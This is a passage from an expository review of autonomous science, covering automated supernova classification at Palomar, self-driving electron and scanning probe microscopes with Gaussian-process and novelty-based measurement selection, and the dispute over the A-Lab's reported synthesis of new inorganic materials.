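An incorrect public classification can mislead astronomers outside the team, who use the register to decide where to point larger telescopes. They may ignore an unusual object if it is listed as an ordinary Type Ia supernova. This can happen even with people in charge, as it did with SN 2020eyj. The survey team compared its spectrum near peak brightness with standard examples, found that it resembled a Type Ia, and registered it as one. Later, material from the explosion ran into gas around the star. The fading levelled off and the spectrum changed. In 2021, Fremling and colleagues thought it might well have been a different kind of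 supernova, from a star that had lost its outer layers.

SNIascore gave the same early spectrum a score of 0.7, with an uncertainty of 0.3. This counted as Type Ia under the looser setting, but would not have met the threshold for public reports. More data from the same instrument at the same moment might not have helped, because the evidence that raised doubts came later.

Other groups can challenge an early classification by adding their own reports to the register, but they need new evidence, and sometimes there is none. SN 2018cne also scored about 0.7, but the team classified it as another type because its brightness did not change over time as a normal Type Ia's does. Fremling and colleagues concede that it could have been a peculiar Type Ia. They had only one spectrum, so they could not tell which it was.

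The rule against duplicate requests saves telescope time, but it makes this problem harder to fix because it stops BTSbot from requesting a second spectrum of an object that already has a classification, even a wrong one. ZTF keeps photographing the object, so its changing brightness can still reveal the mistake, but a person or another group has to notice it and arrange a new spectrum.

### Faster spectra since 2024

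*The BTSbot-nearby discovery of SN 2024jlf* (Rehemtulla, Jacobson-Galán and colleagues, 2025) describes a new use for BTSbot, which had by then sent more than 1,200 automatic requests for spectra. The new program, BTSbot-nearby, looks for very young supernovae in galaxies within about 200 million light years. An object needs only one alert with a BTSbot score above 0.5, provided it appears close to a catalogued nearby galaxy and was absent from an image taken within the previous three and a half days.

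Speed matters much more here. Some massive stars shed gas shortly before they explode, and the explosion briefly makes that gas glow at particular wavelengths. The glow shows how much material the star was losing, but it may last only a day or two. When people request the spectrum of a nearby supernova, they typically get it about a day after the candidate first appears, because they often look through the night's candidates the next morning.

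On 28 May 2024, BTSbot-nearby requested a spectrum of SN 2024jlf, and the SED Machine began observing about seven minutes later, 0.7 days after the first light from the explosion. The early glow disappeared between 1.3 and 1.8 days after first light, so a spectrum taken a day later could easily have missed it. Activity logs suggest that no ZTF astronomer had looked at the object before the observation finished.

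The advantage over other telescopes was smaller in this case. People publicly reported the discovery about two and a half hours after the SED Machine started, and another telescope took a spectrum a little over two hours after that. A separate group then classified the supernova. BTSbot-nearby had automated the choice of target and the observation, but not the announcement. The team also planned to automate discovery reports.

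The looser rule for nearby objects also lets in more errors. Rehemtulla and colleagues ran 18 months of alerts, up to April 2025, through the filters, which selected 77 sources. About 90% were nearby transients. Most of the others were distant transients that lay in the same direction as a nearby galaxy. The filters also missed some nearby transients because the galaxy catalogue was incomplete, a problem that a better neural network would not solve.

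*CCSNscore* (Sharma, Mahabal and colleagues, 2024) presents a classifier for SED Machine spectra of core-collapse supernovae. These supernovae, which SNIascore leaves to people, occur when the core of a massive star collapses. Rehemtulla and colleagues estimated in 2024 that, with SNIascore alone, the system could handle slightly more than half of the survey's bright transients without people.

### Where the approach could work elsewhere

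The Bright Transient Survey suits full autonomy unusually well because its question is narrow and thousands of past classifications are available for training. The spectrum also provides a fairly independent check on the choice of target, since BTSbot works from images and brightness measurements, while SNIascore uses only the spectrum. Fremling and colleagues planned to let SNIascore use brightness measurements too, which might catch more odd objects like SN 2020eyj but would make the check less independent.

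Some of these advantages are hard to reproduce even within astronomy. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile was built for a much larger sky survey, and Rehemtulla and colleagues expected it to produce far more each night than people could scan. They did not expect BTSbot to work reliably on another survey's images. A version that uses only the 25 numbers might be easier to adapt. In tests on ZTF data, it found 99.8% of bright transients, although slightly more of its selections were wrong.

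The supply of spectra would limit Rubin more tightly. IPAC suggested in 2021 that robotic spectrographs with software like SNIascore could classify the many bright transients Rubin would find. But the SED Machine works mainly on objects between magnitudes 18 and 19, and Rubin can detect far fainter ones, which need time on larger telescopes. Without a spectrum, astronomers have to classify a supernova from its changing brightness, which often takes days or weeks of data. A program could still choose targets from Rubin's alerts, but without the quick independent check that made the Palomar system's public reports credible.

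Laboratory instruments raise other difficulties. A microscope team studying a new material may have no archive of labelled examples, and last year's images may not resemble this year's sample. A second measurement may require someone to move the sample or prepare another one. The first measurement may also have damaged the original sample, whereas observing a supernova does not affect it. Astronomers elsewhere can observe the same supernova while it is still bright, but a sample usually sits in one laboratory. The laboratory task most like the supernova search would be a routine search for a familiar defect, with a second instrument that can check each find automatically.

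## Electron and scanning probe microscopes that choose where to measure

Without an archive of labelled examples like BTSbot's, a microscope's software has to learn during the session what is worth measuring, often from fewer than a hundred measurements. Several groups have built microscopes that do this. Most rely on the same few statistical tools, and researchers now understand fairly well how these tools can fail.

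### A quick picture and a slow measurement

An electron or scanning probe microscope can image a whole area, then record a spectrum or a response curve at single points. Each point measurement takes longer and can damage the sample, so teams use the image to decide where to measure.

Lead titanate, the film mentioned earlier, is a ferroelectric, a material with a built-in electric polarisation that a voltage can reverse. The film divides into domains, each polarised in one direction. Piezoresponse force microscopy maps the domains by applying a voltage through the tip and sensing how the surface moves. To measure how the polarisation reverses at one spot, the instrument ramps the voltage up and down and plots the response as a hysteresis loop. Researchers want to know which arrangements of domains produce unusual loops.

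Operators usually choose where to measure by eye, but software can also choose from examples they label. In *An Automated Scanning Transmission Electron Microscope Guided by Sparse Data Analytics* (2021), the operator divides an early image into squares and labels two to ten of them for each kind of feature. The software then finds similar squares in later images, and the microscope can return to those of the kinds the operator selects. The operator can change the target mid-session, but has to know beforehand what it looks like.

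The alternative is to give the instrument a score, such as the area of the hysteresis loop, and have it identify which places are likely to score highly. This requires a prediction at every unmeasured point and an estimate of how reliable each prediction is.

### The Gaussian process

A Gaussian process supplies both. It starts from a kernel, a formula for how strongly the values at two points x and x′ should resemble each other. Liu, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in *Experimental discovery of structure-property relationships in ferroelectric materials via active learning*, use a common one:

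k(x, x′) = s² exp(−(x − x′)² / 2l²)

Here s sets how much the values vary overall, and l is the distance over which they stay similar. The software fits both to the data. Suppose the microscope has measured a list of points X and obtained the values y, expressed as differences from their average. The prediction at an unmeasured point x* is then

mean: μ(x*) = K(x*, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ y

variance: σ²(x*) = K(x*, x*) − K(x*, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ K(X, x*)

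K(x*, X) is a row of kernel values between the new point and each measured point, and K(X, x*) is the same list written as a column. K(X, X) is the table of kernel values between every pair of measured points. Its inverse, marked ⁻¹, keeps a tight cluster of measurements from counting as many independent pieces of evidence. K(x*, x*) is the variance at the new point before any measurement, and the formula subtracts the reduction due to the data. The square root of the remaining variance, σ, is the uncertainty. If the measurements are noisy, the software adds the noise variance to the diagonal of K(X, X).

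For example, suppose s is 1 and the only measurement, taken without noise, is 1 above average. At a distance l from that point, the kernel is about 0.61, so the predicted value is 0.61 above average and the uncertainty is 0.80. At a distance of 2l, the prediction falls to 0.14 above average and the uncertainty rises to 0.99, almost what it would be with no data.

The measured values y do not appear in the variance formula. As Kalinin and colleagues point out, the uncertainty depends directly on where the instrument has measured, and the values affect it only indirectly, when the software refits s and l. They also note that a microscope that always goes to the most uncertain point tends to start at the edges of the image, because nothing beyond them has been measured. To counter this, they multiply the uncertainty by a mask that drops to zero at the border.

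The kernel also encodes assumptions about the physics. The one above suits a property that varies smoothly from place to place. For an atomic lattice, which repeats, Kalinin and colleagues recommend a kernel that can represent periodic patterns.

### Choosing between three sites

The acquisition function turns the prediction and its uncertainty into a decision. The simplest adds them together:

score = mean + k × uncertainty

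Statisticians call this the upper confidence bound because it ranks each site by an optimistic estimate of its value. Suppose three sites remain, and their scores depend on k as follows.

| Site | Mean | Uncertainty | Score, k = 0 | Score, k = 1 | Score, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.05 | **0.70** | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.60 | **0.80** | 1.00 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.75 | **1.10** |

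With k = 0, the microscope measures at A, where the result will probably be good but improve the model very little. For any k between about 0.67 and 1.33, it chooses B. With k = 2, it chooses C, where the model is most uncertain but the result will probably be mediocre. The data are the same in each case and don't determine which k is right.

Setting k is therefore a scientific choice. An operator should keep it low to find one strongly responding spot before the booking ends, and raise it to learn how structure affects response across the whole film. Kalinin and colleagues count the choice of acquisition function as part of the prior knowledge the operator brings to the experiment. That choice also affects which points are measured, so a plain average over them would misrepresent the sample.

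Expected improvement, another common rule, has no k. It asks by how much, on average, a site would beat the best value measured so far, b, counting a failure to beat it as zero:

EI = (μ − b) Φ(z) + σ φ(z), with z = (μ − b)/σ

φ is the height of the standard bell curve at z and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of z. If the best value so far is 0.50, expected improvement picks A. If it is 0.65, the three sites score 0.054, 0.057 and 0.049, and B wins narrowly. Once the record reaches 0.80, A has almost no chance of beating it and the rule picks C. The search thus becomes more adventurous as the record rises, without anyone turning a dial. But it still values a measurement only for the chance of a new record, which suits a hunt for the strongest response better than a survey.

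A related rule, probability of improvement, selects the site most likely to beat the record by any margin. With the record at 0.65, it would select A, which has an 84% chance of doing so, although the likely gain there is small.

### Predicting from the picture

An ordinary Gaussian process on a microscope image treats two points as similar only if they are close together, so it cannot use the similarity between domain walls in opposite corners, which an operator would notice at once. It also becomes much slower when each measurement has several dimensions. Liu and colleagues warn that the calculation can take longer than measuring every point.

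Deep kernel learning deals with both problems. The software cuts out a small patch of the overview image around every candidate point. A neural network g, with adjustable weights w, condenses each patch into a few numbers, and the Gaussian process compares those numbers in place of the coordinates:

k_DKL(x, x′) = k(g(x; w), g(x′; w))

Here x and x′ are the two image patches. The software fits the network's weights and the kernel's settings together, choosing the values that make the existing measurements most probable. The mean and variance formulas stay the same. After a few loops, the model can predict the score at every place in the picture, including places that look like measured ones but are far from them.

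Someone still has to reduce each loop to a single number before the acquisition function can rank anything. Liu and colleagues use quantities such as the loop's area or the voltage at which the polarisation flips. Choosing the quantity requires a physicist's judgement, because the choice affects where the microscope measures.

They first tried the method on a lead titanate film that they had already measured completely, with 10,000 loops on a 100 by 100 grid. They trained the model on a random 15% of the points and had it predict the rest. This checked the predictions against known measurements, but it didn't test how well the method chooses where to measure, because the training points were random. They then ran the method on the live microscope, using expected improvement to select each point.

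In the live experiments, the microscope took largely different routes depending on whether its target came from loops recorded with the voltage on or off. Liu and colleagues conclude that different mechanisms dominate the two kinds of loop. The routes suggest that the two responses depend on different features of the film, but they do not identify the mechanisms. What the model learns holds only for the same material under the same microscope settings, and it cannot predict the effect of changing either, a limit that Liu and colleagues attribute to correlative methods in general.

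### Sparse scanning at Argonne

Some systems of this kind do not use a Gaussian process. Its computing time grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so a thousand points take about a thousand times as long as a hundred. For large images, *Demonstration of an AI-driven workflow for autonomous high-resolution scanning microscopy* (Kandel, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) used FAST, the adaptive scan mentioned in the first section, which needs less computation.

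A test of FAST at Argonne's Advanced Photon Source used an X-ray beam to image the bends in a film of tungsten diselenide a few layers thick, caused by air bubbles trapped beneath it. FAST began by measuring 1% of the points, spread evenly but irregularly, and filled in a rough image between them. For each unmeasured point, a small neural network then estimated how much a measurement there would improve the image. FAST chose the 50 points with the highest estimates, worked out the shortest route through them, measured them and repeated the process from the updated image.

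For each batch, the calculation took about 0.15 seconds and the scanning took about 42 seconds. The network was trained on a single everyday image unrelated to microscopy. One image was enough because the network only had to learn how the values around an unmeasured point relate to the benefit of measuring it.

The live scan covered an area of 20 by 4 micrometres, with 8,000 possible points. Nobody intervened after starting the scripts. By 5% coverage FAST was concentrating its measurements on the edges of the bubbles, and between 15% and 20% the image hardly changed. A full scan of the same area confirmed that FAST had found every bubble in view after measuring less than a quarter of the points. In a separate replay of a stored image with 240,000 positions, image quality levelled off at 27% coverage, well before it did with a regular grid or an irregular but even spread of points.

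FAST works well when the interesting parts of a sample are where the signal changes. Charudatta Phatak, one of the researchers, says in Sagoff (2023), *Using artificial intelligence, scientists develop self-driving microscopy technique*, that boundaries and discontinuities can supply "the vast majority of information about the sample". That is a fair assumption for bubbles in a film, but FAST mostly skips flat regions, so it would be a poor choice for studying slight, gradual variations across them.

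### A score that stands in badly for the question

FAST's score is the expected gain in image quality, which is close to what its users wanted. Often the score matches the scientific question less closely. Kalinin and colleagues imagine a program that uses an electron beam to push foreign atoms, or dopants, closer together inside a crystal. If the reward depends only on the distance between the dopants, the program may learn to shorten it by destroying the crystal.

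That mistake would be easy to spot, but Kalinin's 2026 paper on reward design examines a subtler one. A scientist studying how structure relates to response wants each measurement to reduce the model's error over the whole sample. The instrument cannot calculate that error during the session, because it would need the spectra it has not taken. The usual substitute is the model's own uncertainty, on the assumption that a more certain model is more accurate.

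Kalinin tested this assumption on a stored image of nanoparticles with almost 2,000 electron energy-loss spectra. The program deducted time from a fixed budget before revealing each spectrum to the model, and Kalinin kept 300 spectra hidden to measure the true error. He compared deep kernel learning, a convolutional neural network and a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

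From one step to the next, a fall in a model's uncertainty was nearly useless as a substitute for a fall in its true error. The correlation between the two was close to zero for the random forest (−0.01) and deep kernel learning (0.04). For the neural network it was −0.53, so the model tended to become more confident as it became less accurate. Even with the two better models, about half of the steps with a positive reward made the predictions worse. Kalinin notes that choosing uncertain points may still help over a longer run.

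The reported uncertainties were also too small. If they had been accurate and followed a bell curve, the true value would have fallen within about two uncertainties of the prediction 95% of the time. In the runs that aimed to reduce uncertainty, it did so 84% of the time for the random forest, 73% for deep kernel learning (88% after allowing for measurement noise) and 46% for the neural network. This undermines the choice of k. If a model reports uncertainties half their true size, a scientist who sets k to 2 gets the ranking that belongs to k = 1, and the microscope in the earlier example goes to B when it should have gone to C.

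One of several remedies Kalinin proposes is to give less weight to uncertainty rewards when the model has seen few spectra. The weight is N/(N + N₀), where N is the number of spectra so far and N₀ is the number at which the model has made half of its likely improvement. This weighting left the correlations practically unchanged, at −0.01, 0.04 and −0.54, and Kalinin says that such a weight cannot correct a reward that ranks actions wrongly.

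Another remedy, which he calls knowledge transfer, has better support. Before the session, the team uses existing data to find out which model learns quickly enough to be useful. Deep kernel learning was the most accurate of the three models when trained on all 1,543 available spectra. But its N₀ was about 97, against 31 for the random forest, and in the short simulated sessions the random forest made smaller errors over the sample as a whole. Choosing a model only by its accuracy on the full data would therefore have been a mistake for that purpose. The preliminary spectra came from the same small sample as the test, though, so nobody yet knows how well such advice would apply to a new sample.

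Kalinin also compared his learned controller, which decided when to take an image and when to take a spectrum, with much simpler rules. When the aim was to learn about the whole sample, a rule that alternated between a sharp image and a spectrum had lower errors with all three models. The test favored that rule somewhat, because it used sharp images of exactly the size the rule collects. The result is still a good reason to run a simple rule alongside any elaborate one.

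### A search that settles on one kind of feature

Always measuring where the predicted response is highest can miss the strongest response, even when that is what the scientist wants to find. In Kalinin's simulations, a neural network using this strategy ended with an average best response of 247.97 from each of six different starting points. The sample's maximum was 255, and none of the twelve runs found it. When the same network measured where its predictions were uncertain, three of twelve runs found the maximum. Deep kernel learning showed a similar pattern, finding the maximum in five of twelve runs when it used high predicted values to choose locations and in eight of twelve when it used uncertainty.

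*PATHFINDER* (Barakati, Slautin and colleagues, 2026) describes premature convergence, in which the search finds a promising region early, the model predicts high values for everything that resembles it, and the microscope keeps going back. It never measures rare structures elsewhere that could change the prediction. Earlier systems allowed a person to watch the path and step in when the search got stuck, but PATHFINDER tries to build variety into how the microscope chooses where to measure.

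It scores every candidate on novelty and predicted response. To measure novelty, a neural network called a variational autoencoder condenses each image patch into a point on an abstract map, where similar-looking patches lie close together. A patch is novel if its point lies far from the others. Deep kernel learning predicts the response, as before.

PATHFINDER looks for measurements that extend the range of available trade-offs between novelty and response. It does not add the two scores together, so nobody has to decide in advance how much novelty is worth in units of response. Each measured site can be drawn as a rectangle with one corner at zero, as wide as its novelty and as tall as its response. The next measurement is the one expected to add most to the total area the rectangles cover, with overlaps counted once. For example, two measured sites with (novelty, response) scores of (0.8,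 0.2) and (0.3, 0.7) together cover an area of 0.31. A site at (0.6, 0.5) would add 0.09, while one at (0.2, 0.75) would add only 0.01, despite having the highest response so far. PATHFINDER would choose the site at (0.6, 0.5), although it has neither the highest novelty nor the highest response.

Barakati and colleagues first ran the method on stored electron-microscope data from nanoparticles. It started with ten random measurements and chose further points from 7,755 overlapping patches. The chosen points covered different structures and included places with strong responses. They then used the method on a live scanning probe microscope with a lead titanate film, where the response measured how nonlinearly the surface moved. After ten random measurements, the microscope chose 50 more. Many were at domain boundaries and junctions, and the places with unusual structure only partly coincided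 with those that had a strong response.

The live experiment used two definitions of novelty. In the static version, a patch counted as novel if it was unusual among all the patches in the picture. The adaptive version compared each patch only with those already measured, so each measurement made its surroundings less novel. With the same number of measurements, the adaptive version covered more of the abstract map.

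That is decent evidence for updating novelty during the session, but the measure of success is the same map that the software was rewarded for exploring. The live comparison also doesn't show how far a search that pursued only the response would have fallen behind. An unusual patch isn't necessarily interesting, since a speck of dirt on the film would probably score well for novelty too.

### Drift between the picture and the spectrum

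All these methods pair a spectrum with the patch of image around the point chosen for measurement. However, the sample moves slightly between taking the image and measuring the spectrum, for example because the temperature changes or the stage is still settling. The spectrum then comes from a neighbouring spot, and the model learns to connect it with the wrong structure. More data will not average out this error if the drift keeps going in one direction.

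Kalinin measured the effect by shifting the 17-pixel-wide image patches in his stored data while leaving the spectra where they were. A five-pixel shift raised the random forest's prediction error from 0.28 to 0.53 on a normalised scale, and a ten-pixel shift raised it to 0.62.

The remedy is to take a fresh image, compare it with a reference image to see how far the sample has moved, and correct the position. This takes time, because the microscope must take another image before it can take the spectrum. Taking the image faster does not help much, because a fast image is blurred and makes the correction less reliable. Kalinin simulated three approaches, each with the same amount of time to find the strongest response.

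| Approach | Spectra taken | Average position error (pixels) | Best response found (maximum 255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast images, no correction | 152 | 7.2 | 246.5 |
| Correction at regular intervals | 75 | 1.3 | 241.8 |
| Learned schedule | 115 | 3.5 | 244.9 |

Regular correction cut the position error by more than four-fifths and improved the predictions by about 3%, but it halved the number of spectra. The uncorrected microscope found the strongest responses because it made twice as many attempts. That is enough to show that such a response exists, but anyone trying to identify the structure that causes it would be looking at a patch centred seven pixels from the correct position.

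These tests simulated the drift, the blur and the resources each step used, so they show how the trade-off works but don't determine the best balance for any particular microscope. For real use, Kalinin asks manufacturers to supply time-stamped positions for the stage, scan and detector, so the software can estimate the drift and stop pairing images with spectra when it can no longer track that drift.

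### Changed tips and damaged samples

A scanning probe's tip can also wear down or pick up material from the surface. If this happens during a session, every later response changes, and if the model treats the tip as constant, the change will look like a difference in the sample. An electron microscopist can tune the beam on a separate calibration sample, but Kalinin and colleagues explain that the operator of a scanning tunnelling microscope has to prepare the tip and the surface together, which makes their effects harder to tell apart.

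Some groups have automated instrument upkeep. Barakati and colleagues cite DeepSPM, a system for scanning tunnelling microscopes that selects a region, judges image quality and reconditions the tip when the quality drops. Image quality is a fairly crude check, however, because a tip could plausibly change enough to alter a spectrum while the image still looks acceptable. Kalinin observes that research has mostly treated keeping the instrument in good condition and choosing the next measurement as separate problems. He recommends repeating some measurements to help separate instrument noise from real variation in the sample, but his own simulations included no repeats.

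Damage is harder to correct, because the sample does not recover. Measuring fewer points lowers the total dose, but FAST samples the bubble edges far more densely than the flat film, so the parts that matter most get the least protection. Limiting the dose in each small area would address this more directly. Kalinin wants microscopes to make such limits available to the controlling software and to record the accumulated dose, since a model trained on the undamaged sample no longer describes the damaged one. His simulations left out damage, so they provide no evidence of how well this would work.

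Some measurements work by changing the sample. Recording a hysteresis loop means reversing the polarisation under the tip, which can leave the domains in a different arrangement from the one in the overview image. The image patches around neighbouring points are then out of date, and the microscope may use them to choose its next site. Kalinin and colleagues suggested in 2021 that causal Bayesian optimisation might help, because it compares what the instrument would learn by observing with what it would learn by intervening. The method needs a diagram of what causes what in the sample, and they concede that researchers may not have one. Taking a new overview image is a simpler precaution, though it takes time and, with an electron beam, adds to the dose. It cannot restore the original domains, so a team that doubts a surprising loop has to look for the same structure somewhere the tip has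 not yet been.

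## The A-Lab and its disputed report of new materials

At the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, software decided what each experiment had made, whereas researchers interpreted most of the measurements from the microscopes in the previous section. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) claimed that the A-Lab had made 41 of the 58 novel compounds it attempted in 17 days. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) concluded that it had discovered no new materials.

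Since *Nature* published a correction in January 2026, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* counts 36 successes among 57 targets and no longer claims that the compounds are new to science. (A summary line on PubMed Central's copy still gives the old figures.) The robots impressed even the critics. The dispute is about how the laboratory and its owners interpreted the results.

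### From a target to the next recipe

The researchers took their targets from the Materials Project, a database of computed crystal properties. A program selected compounds that calculations predict to be stable, or very nearly so, and that were missing from the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), a large catalogue of known structures. It also removed compounds likely to react with air, which left 146. The researchers then chose those whose ingredients, called precursors, were easy to obtain.

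For each target, a machine-learning model trained on published syntheses proposes up to five recipes, and a second model proposes a temperature. Robots weigh and mix the powders, heat them for four hours, grind the product and place it in an X-ray diffractometer for eight minutes. Software identifies the crystalline substances, called phases, in the powder and estimates the amount of each. If the target makes up more than half of the product, the A-Lab counts the attempt as a success. Otherwise, a program called ARROWS3 chooses another recipe.

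ARROWS3 identifies which pairs of substances reacted and avoids routes that stall at a very stable intermediate. One route to the phosphate CaFe₂P₂O₉ passed through two intermediates that left only 8 millielectronvolts per atom to drive the final step. The program found another route that left 77, and the yield rose by about 70%. Most of the successes did not need ARROWS3, since recipes based on the literature produced 30 of the 36 in the corrected count.

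The cycle depends heavily on the identification step. If the software wrongly reports that a sample is mostly the target material, the A-Lab stops trying to make that material. If the software misidentifies an intermediate, the mistake enters the database of reactions that ARROWS3 uses to rule out later recipes.

### How diffraction identifies a powder

A crystal contains layers of atoms at regular spacings. X-rays scattered from successive layers reinforce one another only at certain angles, which Bragg's law gives:

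λ = 2d sin θ

Here λ is the X-ray wavelength, d is the distance between layers and θ is the angle between the beam and the layers. Diffraction plots show intensity against 2θ, the angle through which the beam turns. With the copper X-rays that laboratories commonly use, λ is 1.54 ångströms, so a peak at 21.1° means a spacing of 1.54 / (2 × sin 10.55°), or about 4.2 ångströms. The positions of the peaks give the size and shape of the crystal's repeating unit, and their heights depend on which atoms sit where. In a mixed powder, the patterns of all the phases overlap.

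To interpret such a pattern, chemists use Rietveld refinement. They propose a set of phases, calculate the pattern that this mixture should give, and let a program adjust the proposal until the calculated curve comes as close as possible to the measured one. The program can change the size of each repeating unit, the amount of each phase, the widths of the peaks and the background. The usual measure of the remaining mismatch is

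R_wp = √[ Σ w (y_obs − y_calc)² / Σ w y_obs² ]

where y_obs and y_calc are the measured and calculated intensities at each angle, and the weights w give more influence to more precise readings. A perfect fit scores zero.

A low score doesn't prove that the proposed phases are right, because a different set might fit just as well. A high score is also ambiguous. Leeman and colleagues point out that slightly wrong peak shapes can raise the score as much as a peak that the model misses, although the missed peak may show that the whole model is wrong. *Fantastic Scientific Agents and How to Build Them* (2026) says that Rietveld refinement is hard to automate fully because the standard score can mislead in both ways.

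The A-Lab automated the job in two stages. First, a neural network trained on simulated patterns identified the likely phases. The software repeated each identification 100 times, switching off random parts of the network as SNIascore does, and took the most common answer. The A-Lab had no measured patterns for its targets, so Szymanski and colleagues simulated them from the computed structures after correcting errors in the structures' calculated size. A second program, trained by trial and error, then carried out the Rietveld refinement to reduce the difference between the measured and calculated curves. Like the microscope rewards in the previous section, this difference was only a substitute for the scientific question of whether the target explained the pattern better than known compounds did.

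### Why two structures can give nearly the same pattern

The Materials Project assigns one kind of atom to each site in a crystal, because its calculations cannot represent a site as half nickel and half magnesium. In real crystals, atoms of similar size and charge often share a set of sites at random, which chemists call compositional disorder. An ordered crystal and a disordered one can have the same composition and almost the same framework.

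A simplified example shows when X-rays can distinguish an ordered structure from a disordered one. Two stacks of equally spaced layers each contain equal numbers of atoms A and B. Pure layers of A and B alternate in the ordered stack, while every layer of the disordered stack has the same random mixture. An atom scatters X-rays roughly in proportion to its number of electrons, Z.

Both stacks give a main peak at the angle where all the layers reinforce one another, with a height proportional to (Z_A + Z_B)². The ordered stack also gives an extra peak at a lower angle, where neighbouring layers partly cancel, with a height proportional to (Z_A − Z_B)². In the disordered stack the layers are the same on average, so they cancel completely and the extra peak disappears. Relative to the main peak, its height in the ordered stack is therefore

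((Z_A − Z_B) / (Z_A + Z_B))²

| Atoms A and B | Electrons | Extra peak, relative to the main peak |
|---|---|---|
| Magnesium and nickel | 12 and 28 | 16% |
| Chromium and iron | 24 and 26 | 0.16% |
| Tin and antimony | 50 and 51 | 0.01% |

Real crystals contain other atoms and more complicated arrangements, so these figures are only a rough guide. But they explain why the same question was easy to answer for some of the A-Lab's products and nearly impossible for others.

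Magnesium and nickel are the easy case. The predicted form of Mg₃NiO₄ is ordered and should give an extra peak near 21.1°. Leeman and colleagues found no such peak in the A-Lab's data. The pattern matched a common structure in which magnesium and nickel mix at random, and the size of the repeating unit suggested three magnesium atoms for each nickel atom, just as the recipe intended. The sample thus had the right composition, but it belonged to a family of magnesium–nickel oxides that chemists had studied for years. (The A-Lab's first attempts had failed, and the researchers reground and reheated the sample by hand, so it was not among the 41.)

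The predicted ordered structure of Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃ and a known disordered one give almost identical X-ray diffraction patterns, so no one can tell from the A-Lab's pattern whether the compound's atoms were ordered. Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃ was one of five related lead–antimony compounds among the claimed successes, and chemists had described disordered versions of all five in the 1980s.

### What the critics found

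Leeman and colleagues examined 43 claimed products, including two that had needed human help. The original data classed 36 of them as full successes and seven as partial ones. (The 36 successes in the 2026 correction are a different set.) In 35 of the 36 full successes, the critics found at least one of these errors:

- The fit was too poor to support any conclusion (18 compounds).
- The structure fitted to the data differed from the predicted one (8).
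- The predicted structure was ordered, nothing in the data showed that order, and a known disordered version existed (24).
- The compound was already known (3).

The A-Lab's model for Ba₂ZrSnO₆ fit poorly, leaving several clear peaks unexplained. The critics could account for all the obvious peaks with two known barium compounds and two leftover precursors, tin oxide and zirconium oxide. If they are right, the reaction had not finished, and the A-Lab reported a mixture of known substances as its target.

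The critics accept that the A-Lab probably made three of its targets as predicted, but other groups had already reported all three between 2021 and 2023. The critics find the diffraction evidence convincing for only one, CaFe₂P₂O₉, whose recipe ARROWS3 had improved. Google DeepMind, whose stability predictions the A-Lab used as a cross-check, had taken its copy of the ICSD in 2021. The later reports therefore support the predictions, even though they mean the A-Lab did not discover the compounds.

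The critique also has limits. Leeman and colleagues reconstructed the diffraction data from published graphs, which made it less precise, and they do not claim that their fits are definitive. For many of the compounds, they matched the pattern to known phases without a full refinement. They also say that chemists may still make the ordered compounds by other routes. They argue that known materials explain the data well enough, so anyone claiming a new material has to show why the known ones are not an adequate explanation.

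### The reply and the correction

Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, answered the first criticisms on LinkedIn in December 2023. Chemistry World (2024) reports that he supplied more data to support the claimed syntheses and agreed that a person could refine the patterns better. He wrote that the aim was "to show what an autonomous laboratory can achieve", without outside help from human experts.

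That fairly describes an experiment in automation, but it doesn't establish what was in the samples. The 2026 *Author Correction* addresses this much more directly. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues refined the patterns again by hand and checked whether any known phase other than the target could explain the peaks. They report that for 36 compounds, they could get a satisfactory fit only by including the target. For four more, they could not distinguish the target from known phases using the pattern. They add that reviewers assessed this new analysis after publication.

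The new fits substantially answer the complaint about poor refinements. A bad automated fit shows that the software's evidence was weak, but the compound may still have been in the sample. Leeman and colleagues wrote before the new analysis, so their counts do not apply to it.

The A-Lab team now says it meant that the materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". The original paper said that, to the best of the team's knowledge, 52 of the 58 targets had no earlier synthesis reports. The corrected version acknowledges earlier reports of the same or closely related compositions for many of them. The team also removed one target, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, because it had been in the training data by mistake. With these changes, the success rate fell from 71% to 63% for targets and from 37% to 30% for recipes.

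The two groups still disagree about disorder. Szymanski and colleagues count a synthesis as successful if it produces the ordered target or a partly disordered version of it, because databases list materials as ordered even when they form with some disorder. Leeman and colleagues reject this, since order can affect a material's magnetic, electrical and catalytic behaviour. They object most strongly when chemists already know the disordered version.

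This disagreement also affects how to read the new analysis, because a fit with a long-known disordered compound can confirm a success if a disordered version counts as the target, but is otherwise evidence against one. Better diffraction data would settle some cases, but much of the dispute is about what the A-Lab was meant to make. The A-Lab team's definition seems reasonable for testing whether computed predictions lead to compounds that a robot can make. It would not support the claim to have discovered new materials, which the team has now withdrawn.

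The two groups also disagree about purity. Leeman and colleagues say that solid-state chemists do not normally call a sample a success when the target makes up just over half of it. Szymanski and colleagues accept that many samples contain prominent by-products, and suggest heating them for longer and regrinding them between heatings.

### Which check would have caught which error

| Error | Check that would have caught it | Who could have made the check |
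|---|---|---|
| Large peaks left unexplained | Compare the measured and calculated patterns peak by peak | A program or an expert |
| Order reported without evidence | Fit ordered and disordered versions, and examine the peaks that differ | Either, if the patterns differ enough; otherwise another kind of measurement |
| Fitted structure not the one predicted | Compare the two structure files and report any change | A simple program |
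| Known compound reported as new | Search current databases and papers, including disordered structures | A program for exact matches, an expert for close relatives |

Some of these problems came from human decisions rather than the A-Lab's software. When an automated fit was poor, people took over and tried a disordered structure if they suspected disorder. This was sensible, but the paper should have made clear that compounds fitted this way did not have the predicted structure. People also set the test for novelty before the robots started. The Materials Project contains no disordered compounds, so a material that chemists knew only in disordered form could look new.

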